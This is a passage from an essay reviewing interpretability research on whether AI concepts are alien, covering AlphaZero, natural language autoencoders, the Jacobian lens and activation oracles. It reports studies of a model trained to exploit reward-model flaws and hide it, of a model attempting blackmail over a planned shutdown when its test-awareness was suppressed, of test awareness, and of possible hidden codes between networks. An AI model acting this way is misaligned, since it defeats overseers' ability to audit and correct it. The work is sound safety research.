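2. A property, such as "the model is representing Paris", holds in some of these states and not in others. Every property therefore corresponds to a subset of Z, and every subset counts as a property, whether or not it makes sense to anyone.
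3. A description is a finite string of symbols, in English, mathematics or code. One could arrange all such strings in a single endless list, with the shortest first.
4. Each description picks out at most one property, so the describable properties also fit on an endless list.
5. If Z is infinite, no endless list contains all its subsets. Some properties therefore have no description.

Step 5 is a theorem of Georg Cantor's. To prove it, we start with an endless list of described properties and an endless supply of states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. We then define a new property that holds in z₁ exactly when the first property on the list does not, holds in z₂ exactly when the second does not, and so on. The new property differs from every listed property in at least one state, so it can't be on the list.

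Real networks store numbers with limited precision, which makes Z finite. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that in practice the gap comes from the length of descriptions. An activation with 4,096 values of 16 bits each has N = 2^65,536 possible states, and there are 2^N properties of those states. Fewer than 2^(N−10) descriptions are shorter than N−10 bits, so they cover fewer than one property in a thousand. For nearly all properties, no description is much shorter than a list that records, for every state, whether the property holds.

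The mathematics is sound, but it covers all possible properties, and nearly all of these are arbitrary collections of states that would be useless to any network. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to experiments to find out which properties trained models represent. Everything that a real network computes has a finite description, because the network itself is one. Specifying that a certain direction exceeds a certain strength, for example, takes 4,096 numbers and a threshold, or about eight kilobytes. Any feature that researchers can locate by a repeatable procedure also has a finite description, namely the procedure. So the representations that Pierucci and colleagues hope to find would all have finite descriptions.

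The argument doesn't favour machine inspectors either. An AI that reasons about another AI also uses finite strings, so Cantor's proof applies to its list as much as to ours. But a machine can handle longer descriptions. It can store an eight-kilobyte direction exactly and compare it with thousands of others, while a person can't keep even one in mind. This advantage matters only if the long description has no short equivalent in concepts that people have or could learn, and counting subsets can't settle whether one exists.

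### Finding a concept before understanding it

Pierucci and colleagues draw a distinction that is more useful for experiments, between designating a representation and interpreting it in human concepts. They propose looking for representations that researchers can designate much better than they can interpret. Researchers would first find a structure that recurs across many inputs. They would then intervene on it and compare the effects with those of intervening on random directions, to make sure that they weren't simply disrupting the model. The structure becomes a candidate if it stays the same while different methods give it weak or changing labels.

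Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might call this "violated expectation", but the model could be tracking something more exact. They say they invented this example and their whole catalogue of sample representations. One of these, the "echoid", would make words far apart in a text more likely to share a feature of spelling, which is strange but easy to state. They do not report finding an alien representation in any actual model.

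Most methods for finding concepts in a model, including probes, begin with a human label. Network Dissection, for example, compares a network's units with a fixed list of visual concepts. Such methods can find only what somebody thought to look for, so they can't be used to count the concepts they miss. Sparse autoencoders start without labels, but researchers still tend to rate them more highly when people can name the results. Researchers may keep finding familiar concepts because models mostly contain them, or because the tools select for them.

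This is a good reason not to treat the successes of interpretability as evidence for Explanatory Optimism. But a feature that nobody can label isn't evidence for alien concepts either. It might be an artefact of the autoencoder. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoder features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation. Even if the model does use the feature, we would expect unstable labels whether the concept is unnamed, slow to learn or unlearnable. Someone would have to try teaching it to people to find out which it is.

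### Patterns that people could not see

For some years the best-known candidates for alien concepts came from image recognition. Researchers had found that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier call a dog a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the classifier was responding to patterns that people can't see but that do help predict the label. To test this, they altered pictures so that a classifier would misread them, then labelled each picture with the classifier's wrong answer. To a person, the new collection had dogs marked "cat" and ships marked "frog". A new classifier trained only on this collection got about 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten categories and about 95% for normal training.

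Later work made these patterns look less important and less alien. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li and colleagues, 2023) found that the patterns were largely useless to networks trained without labels, which suggests that they are partly shortcuts specific to one kind of training. *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (Veerabadran and colleagues, 2023) showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Even when the changes were too small for people to point out, they chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance.

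The difficulty here is in seeing the pattern. Someone could still write it down as a formula and use a computer to check pictures against it. No one needed to see the pattern to know that the classifier was using it to tell cats from dogs.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides a better test, because experts can try to learn what the machine knows and others can score the result. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), researchers recovered many human chess concepts from its network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues got a more mixed result with a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could decode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers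 but only 50–65% in deeper ones, and they describe the deeper representations as alien. The drop shows only that the human concepts are harder to decode there, and people might be able to learn what the network uses instead.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for AlphaZero's own concepts without deciding in advance what they were. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and searched for a direction *v* in its activations that was stronger in the preferred one. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations at the same step of the two continuations, the condition is

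*v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step

subject to which the search makes ‖*v*‖₁ as small as possible, so that *v* has few non-zero entries. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions in which two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

This produced many candidates, which Schut and colleagues filtered in two steps. They wanted concepts that could be taught, so they first tried to teach each one to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For the concepts they report, the student learned faster from the positions illustrating the concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute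 that figure to how they chose the student, so it doesn't mean that all the removed candidates were unteachable.

Schut and colleagues also filtered for novelty, keeping a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

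Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

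| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The small weakness let AlphaZero give up its queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. The grandmaster called a similar idea in another puzzle "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind both puzzles in a few sentences, but warn that their words may not capture it fully and admit that it isn't obvious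 what the two positions have in common.

The study was small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues note that the players may have improved partly because they had learned to expect counterintuitive moves, although they think such experienced players are less prone to this. It is also hard to tell whether the grandmasters acquired AlphaZero's concept or a rough substitute that gives the right move about half the time. Still, the results fit the description of a slow concept well, because the grandmasters began to use something that nobody could put into words for them.

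We can't tell from the study how many concepts AlphaZero has that people can't learn, because the method selected for concepts that could be taught. The five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve are not good candidates for such concepts, since a handful of puzzles is too little training to conclude that nobody could learn them.

AlphaZero also shows that premises (1) and (2) can both hold without overlapping in the way the bottleneck argument needs. Its play depends on concepts that surprised world champions, but everyone knows it is trying to win. Its intermediate aims are less clear. To know what AlphaZero was trying to achieve with the bishop, an observer would need something close to its own concept. If an AI agent's dangerous aims were intermediate ones like these, knowing its final goal would not be enough to identify them.

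### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe the chess concepts as "alien, but learnable". They argue that people should coin new words for such concepts, much as chess players coined "fork" and "pin". A new word is short, combines with other words, and reminds people not to assume they already understand the concept. For example, researchers used the name "sentiment neuron" for a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, since what it tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

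In their paper, they assume rather than show that people and machines have different concepts. They also grant that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, if at great length, but they object that such descriptions are too clumsy to think with, as if one had to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. So new words would be worth having even if machines had no concepts that people lack.

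To show how this could work, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They adjusted only the embedding of each new word, using pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contained it. Two of the three words taught Gemma human concepts, one about the length of answers and the other about their variety. The third was for teaching people a concept of Gemma's. They had Gemma score its own responses, and trained the word to mean whatever made a response good by those scores. Answers to requests for an extremely "good" response, in this new sense, averaged 3.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for requests for an extremely "not good" one. By reading the answers, people could learn that Gemma gives high marks to effusive writing and low marks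 to refusals, which is useful to know but can be said in plain English.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word that made a later Gemma model answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". Asking the unmodified model for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had never been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because models respond to them as if they were related, though people see no connection.

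They then tested seven concepts more systematically. For each, they trained a new word, asked Gemma what the word meant, and put the answer into a prompt in place of the word. They used both single-word synonyms and longer descriptions, which another model wrote from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. The table shows how far each method moved Gemma from its normal behaviour towards the training examples, as a percentage of the distance between the two. Above 100%, the behaviour was even more marked than in the examples.

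| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

None of this shows that Gemma has a concept people lack. The experimenters chose all seven concepts, and anyone can understand "answer in one sentence". Only the model's use of the word "lack" is unfamiliar. Some of the odd synonyms may not reflect the trained meaning. For the word that meant using "like" often, Gemma offered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", probably because training started from the embedding of "single".

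But the results suggest that any description a model writes of its own states could mislead a person, even if it works well when another model reads it. "Lack" carries the right meaning from Gemma to Gemini, but a person who read it in a report would misunderstand it. Verbalizers, which turn activations into sentences, could have the same problem.

Another of the trained words shows how much designation and interpretation can differ. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained it to make Gemma produce answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. That definition is easy to understand, and a computer can check whether an answer meets it, but few people could look at two answers and tell which one Gemini would find more probable. Gemma succeeded 28% of the time when given five examples in a prompt, against 67% with the trained word.

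### Translating a concept and learning it

Premise (3) is that people can use a finding only after restating it in their own concepts. Philosophers have debated for decades whether one can understand a language only by translating it. If one can understand a language without translating it, people may also be able to use a finding without restating it.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) applies a thought experiment by W. V. Quine to neural networks. A linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language, who points to a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or an animal in a certain position, and pointing doesn't settle which. Demichelis compares this to an image classifier whose training images showed wolves only in snow, and which learned to associate the label "wolf" with the snow. An inspector who tries to label a feature from the inputs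 that activate it has the same problem as the linguist, but has the advantage of being able to make up new inputs and see what happens.

Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we could never have evidence of a completely untranslatable language. To work out what speakers mean, a listener has to work out what they believe at the same time, which is possible only by assuming that the speakers are right about most things. If no such interpretation succeeds, the listener has no reason to think the noises are a language at all. By the same reasoning, if nobody could make any sense of an AI's goals, it would be unclear why anyone should say it had goals.

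Premise (2) requires only that a few important variables resist translation while the rest are familiar. Davidson thought such local differences make sense against a background of agreement, but he argued that even then nothing clearly separates a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is also active when a character bluffs at poker. The model may have a broader concept than ours, or it may have our concept and the mistaken belief that bluffing breaks the rules. An inspector could change what the model believes about poker and see whether the feature stops being active, but many cases will be harder to separate.

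Thomas Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, objected that this debate had confused translating a language with learning it. Quine's linguist might become bilingual, using "gavagai" exactly as the locals do, and still find that English has no equivalent. Kuhn's main example was eighteenth-century chemistry. No modern term, or combination of terms, can replace "phlogiston" wherever it occurs in the old texts, but historians learn to use the word correctly by learning it together with the theory's other terms. If Kuhn is right, Ayonrinde and Jaburi are too quick to treat untranslatable concepts as incomprehensible.

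So premise (3) leaves out the possibility that people add the model's concept to their own. The grandmasters did something like this when they found AlphaZero's moves more often after training, without restating the idea behind them in older chess terms. An inspector could try the same with feature 2,917 by showing people texts, asking whether the feature will be active in each, and telling them the answer. If they became good at predicting its activity in new texts, they would have a concept close to the model's.

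These experiments make premise (2) harder to defend as it stands, because none of them produced a concept that people failed to learn after training hard. It would be easier to defend the weaker premise that some concepts take longer to learn than an inspection allows. AlphaZero's students had spent most of their lives on chess, and each worked on only three or four concepts. The imaginary dictionary that contains entry 2,917 has 32,768 candidate features, and the next model might need a new dictionary, depending on how much the concepts of separately trained models overlap. An inspector with limited time would have to choose which features to learn before knowing what they meant, perhaps by how strongly each one affected the model's actions.

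Learning also helps only the people who do it. Someone who spent a year learning to recognise what 2,917 tracks might be able to tell at a glance whether a plan served the model's goal. But the developers and regulators who had to act on that judgement would lack that training, so they would still depend on what the expert could tell them in words they already knew.

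## What is lost when a model's state is put into words

According to premise (3), restating a finding in human concepts loses information about the model's goals. Researchers can now measure part of this loss. Some turn an activation into a paragraph and try to rebuild the activation from the paragraph alone. Others isolate the part of an activation that the model could put into words, remove it, and see what the model can no longer do.

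### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but with a short text in place of the list of dictionary entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It has four steps.

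1. Researchers run the subject model on some text and record the activation *h* at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A verbalizer, which starts out as a copy of the subject model, receives *h* in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens.
3. A second network, the reconstructor, reads the description and produces its own version of the activation, *ĥ*. It never receives *h* or the original text.
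4. Training adjusts both networks to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*.

The score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation, and E means the average over many activations. A reconstructor that ignores the description and always produces *h̄* scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the activations' average squared distance from *h̄* is 0.5 and the reconstructions' average squared error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

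Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both networks on examples. To make these, they had another Claude model read passages that broke off partway and note what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. The verbalizer learned to produce these notes from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the notes. This first stage typically gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then rewarded the verbalizer for good reconstructions and raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

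The finished descriptions therefore leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained. A text this short must lose some information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so 500 tokens carry at most about 8,500 bits. An activation with 4,096 values of 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits.

But variance is a poor guide to what matters for goals, because the missing part could be noise or could include the one feature that a goal depends on. The formula also measures distances from the average activation, so a feature with the same strength everywhere adds nothing to the score. The reconstructor can learn to put such a feature into every *ĥ*, and the verbalizer can then omit it without lowering the score. A goal that a model pursued all the time might produce a constant feature like this. In practice, a verbalizer can still detect such a goal, and in one auditing comparison it helped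 an AI investigator identify an objective that researchers had hidden in a model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry about information that a model can't put into words at all. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

### Good reconstructions from false statements

The verbalizer and reconstructor might have come to use the wording of the descriptions as a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, and gave the results to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. A code that depended on particular English words would not have survived translation, so most of the information must be in the text's meaning. Cutting the descriptions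 to two or three sentences did reduce the scores substantially, as did removing claims that contradicted each other.

However, many of the claims in the descriptions were false. In one case, the subject model was processing a text about Korean historical records, and the description named a royal chronicle that did not appear in the text. Broad claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

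The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training while reconstruction improved, so a high FVE does not mean that a description is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting an irrelevant one. The reconstructor can presumably still infer from the name of the wrong Korean chronicle that the text is about Korean history. A person would take the name literally and be misled, much as they would be by Gemma's use of "lack".

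Researchers can check such claims against the text the subject model was reading, but they have no equivalent reference for claims about its beliefs or aims, so they have to test those indirectly. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after giving it a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so the descriptions had captured something that affected its choice. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the publicly available version of the model.

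Verbalizers can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the verbalizer's description of any of them referred to a test. This happened in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. That was two sessions, and in both the user was discussing how to design tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 actual tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. When the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, the rate stayed the same or fell. They warn against treating these percentages as a measure of how strongly the model suspects a test, because the choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary.

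### A code that people could not read

The FVE score doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments without examples to imitate, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore introduced the examples. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from how it wrote at the start.

These runs suggest that two machines can share a code that no person reads, and that they may develop one without any pressure towards secrecy. If training rewards only accurate transmission, ordinary language is one of many codes that would work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would probably produce hidden codes despite their precautions, though they have not seen this happen.

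The garbled runs are weaker evidence for the bottleneck argument than they may seem. An unreadable text can have ordinary contents, as a compressed file of an English novel does, so better reconstruction during a garbled run does not show that the code carried anything a good English description would have left out. The two networks also started as copies of the same model and trained together on this one task, so AIs from different developers would have to arrive at a shared code in some other way.

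### The words an activation makes more likely

Another way to test premise (3) is to find out how much of a model's reasoning takes place in a form it could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens for this purpose. The lens estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later.

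Suppose someone slightly raises one number in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of a number in the middle layer and a number in the final layer. The lens uses an average Jacobian for each layer ℓ:

*J*(ℓ) = E[ ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*) ]

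The average runs over positions *t*, all positions *t′* from *t* onwards, and 1,000 texts. If raising a number by 0.1 raises a final number by 0.2 in one text and by 0.4 in another, the sensitivities are 2 and 4, and their average is 3.

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by *J*(ℓ) and apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores give a ranked list of words. In a single text, an activation might make a word more likely for reasons specific to that text. Averaging over many texts removes most of these effects and leaves a general tendency to produce the word.

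The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that one can build by adding a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. Any activation has a part in the J-space and a remainder outside it. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

### What fails without the J-space

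Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers asked it for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer on 70% of 50 such two-step questions.

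Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a direction outside the J-space would work just as well. They built a probe for each unspoken intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. The J-space part held about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but exchanging it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Exchanging the remainder worked on 28%. This fell to 6% when the researchers also kept the relevant J-space values fixed, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space. In these tasks, a description could omit most of the variance and still keep most of what determined the answer.

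The researchers then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a band of layers. They spared the directions for words the model was about to say, so that they would test its reasoning and not just its ability to produce those words. Even heavy suppression hardly affected its performance on multiple-choice questions, judgements of grammar or sentiment, or finding an answer in a passage. Its performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. It became worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model left intact, at translation, summaries, analogies, trivia questions, simple ciphers and sonnets. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell less when it could write out its working, probably because it could then refer back to the intermediate steps.

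A model can rely on the J-space for a piece of information in one task but not in another. Researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, the model keeps track of the length of a line of text so that it can break the line in the right place, but the length appears in the J-space only when someone asks a question that depends on it.

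This provides a good reply to premise (3). Putting an activation into words may lose most of it, but much of what is lost concerns grammar, line lengths and other things the model handles automatically. An inspector looking for dangerous goals cares more about planning, such as weighing options and deciding what to conceal. If planning takes place mainly in the J-space, then the part of the activation the inspector needs can be put into words.

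### Whether goals are in the J-space too

Some of the experiments come close to testing this. One used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the automated scoring of AI answers and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words at the start of its replies, even to neutral questions such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective.

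In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that discovers from company emails that the executive planning to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model identified the situation as a test in its written reasoning 71% of the time, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it identified the test only 3% of the time and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its suspicion had therefore been in the J-space, and was one reason it had not attempted blackmail.

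Chalmers's objection to concept lists also applies to these lists of words, because a model with "reward" and "bias" active might be exploiting biased rewards, avoiding them or merely classifying them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens doesn't show how the concepts fit together. The researchers also knew the hidden objective. An inspector who didn't know it might give little weight to "reward" in a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

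The lens can name only concepts that match a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection" separately, and a concept with no name might not show up at all. This weakens the reply to premise (3), because the two-step questions all had intermediate steps the experimenters could name, such as a spider or a country. The results show that the model uses its word-like directions when a suitable word exists, but not how it reasons with a concept like the one behind AlphaZero's bishop moves. Some readouts also made no sense to the researchers, who can't say whether these are noise or content they failed to recognise.

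Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the J-space, and they warn that a harmful behaviour might become practised enough to bypass it. The same could be true of a basic goal. A model might deliberate about how to get something without ever deliberating about whether to want it, just as a chess player thinks about moves and not about whether to win. In that case the J-space would show the model's plans but not the final goal behind them.

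### The comparison with human thought

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain's many specialised processes run mostly outside awareness, and a person becomes conscious of information when the brain makes it available to all of them at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, assess the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They exchanged ideas with the Anthropic team while it was still revising its paper, so their view is informed but not fully independent.

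Dehaene and Naccache found many similarities between the J-space and the human workspace, including limited capacity and the split between flexible and automatic tasks. They also listed differences. The brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers. Claude has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights. They also questioned whether content enters the J-space in the sudden, all-or-nothing way that it enters the human workspace. Later experiments with ambiguous inputs suggested that it does, at least in part. The J-space can hold about 25 active words, compared with the three or four items usually estimated for people, but many of those words turned out to be aspects of the same idea.

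Dehaene and Naccache make another comparison that bears more directly on premise (3). People can report some of their slow, step-by-step thinking, but they often invent explanations for other things they do. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space has a similar limit, and cite earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it actually used. A report drawn from the J-space could therefore describe the J-space's contents accurately but still be wrong about why the model acted.

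The importance of words may also be specific to language models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space takes the form of words because text is nearly all that these models read and produce. They predict that a model that generates images could develop a visual part of its workspace. An AI that controlled a robot might do more of its planning in forms that are hard to put into words.

### Asking questions about activations

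A natural language autoencoder describes whatever helps with reconstruction, and the lens returns a list of words. An inspector with a specific question could instead use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after a given point. At test time, the researchers put a question and some placeholder tokens into the oracle's prompt and added the subject model's activations at the placeholders.

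One test used models that give hints about a secret word without saying it. Researchers had trained the word into each model's weights, and it did not appear in the text the models were processing. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. In another test, the models had learned facts about fictional people, and the oracle had to recover a person's favourite food or sport from activations on a sentence containing only the name. Oracles for three open models averaged about 14%, up from 5% without training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

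These tests keep the answer out of the text because an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this problem text inversion. Suppose an assistant flatters a user throughout a conversation, and someone asks an oracle what the assistant's goal is. The oracle might answer "approval" because it found that goal in the activations, or because it reconstructed the flattery and guessed the goal from it.

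Some benchmarks for verbalizers don't distinguish between reading the subject model's internals and inferring the answer from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks they used to track their verbalizers' progress, without any access to the subject model's internals. They used the tasks only to compare one verbalizer with another. Karvonen and colleagues report that when an earlier team first tried the test with fictional people, verbalizers did not do significantly better than chance.

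Bauer and colleagues tried to train their oracles not to rely on text inversion. They split a model's written reasoning in two, took activations from the first part, and asked the oracles questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. Together with other changes, this raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The new oracles were less vague but still often made things up. Bauer and colleagues add that, in many settings, reading the model's written reasoning gives the same insight.

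### How confident an oracle should be

An auditor could tolerate wrong answers if the oracle signalled which ones to doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether oracles can do this on the secret-word task, using four oracles and 20 possible words. The researchers asked each oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also asked the same question 20 times and measured how often the answers agreed. The last two columns of the table give the probability that a correct answer received a higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 50% is no better than chance.

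| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from the 20 words | Confidence it stated | Agreement among 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether an answer was correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers was much more informative. Bauer and colleagues likewise found that keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy on a secret-word task from 47% to 94%, though only 19% of the questions still had answers.

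The oracle does better choosing among the 20 words than answering in free text, which shows that some of the information reaches the oracle but is lost when it writes its answer. Nearly all the wrong answers in free text named none of the candidates. The oracle would write something generic, such as "secret" or "password". When Torrielli and colleagues had it score all 20 candidates for the same activations, the correct word came first in a third to a half of those cases.

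However, nobody has a complete list of the goals an AI might have. If an inspector gave an oracle 20 possible goals to choose from, the oracle would pick one even if the real goal was not on the list. A list limited to goals that people had thought of would therefore hide the cases that concern defenders of premise (2), in which the AI has a goal that nobody has thought of.

### Oracles that learn not to mention something

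Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a particular model's activations can make the oracle worse at reading what that model hides. They trained several copies of one model to conceal different words, such as "leaf" and "moon", and then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy.

The effect was clearest for copies trained only on the secret-word game that still gave hints. An oracle trained on the original model named their hidden words 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret were right 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%. For copies that refused to give hints, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

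A likely explanation is that the hidden word was present throughout the oracle's training but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. An oracle could learn to ignore a goal that influenced everything a model did in the same way, especially if the developers who trained the oracle didn't know about the goal and so never asked about it.

"Leaf" and "moon" are familiar words, so this kind of loss isn't due to alien concepts. Bersia and Gaintseva found that simple probes could still detect the hidden word inside an oracle that failed to name it. A machine inspector that used the oracle's internal numbers instead of its answers might therefore detect words the oracle fails to name. But the experimenters already knew which words to train their probes to detect.

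## Whether separately trained minds form the same concepts

Most of the verbalizers and oracles described so far began as copies of the models they read. An AI that examined a separately trained model would have to relate that model's activations to its own concepts. Premise (4), that a machine inspector can use the subject model's variables as they are, assumes that those variables would be less alien to the inspector than they are to people.

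- *All minds converge.* If any capable learner ends up with the same concepts, a machine inspector will have the subject model's concepts, but so will people.
- *No minds converge.* If every learner ends up with its own concepts, the subject model's features are as alien to another machine as they are to us.
- *Machines converge with each other but not with people.* Only here does a machine inspector have concepts that help it and that people lack.

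In the first two cases, a machine could still be the better inspector because it works faster and remembers more, but a large enough team of people with good tools could in principle match it.

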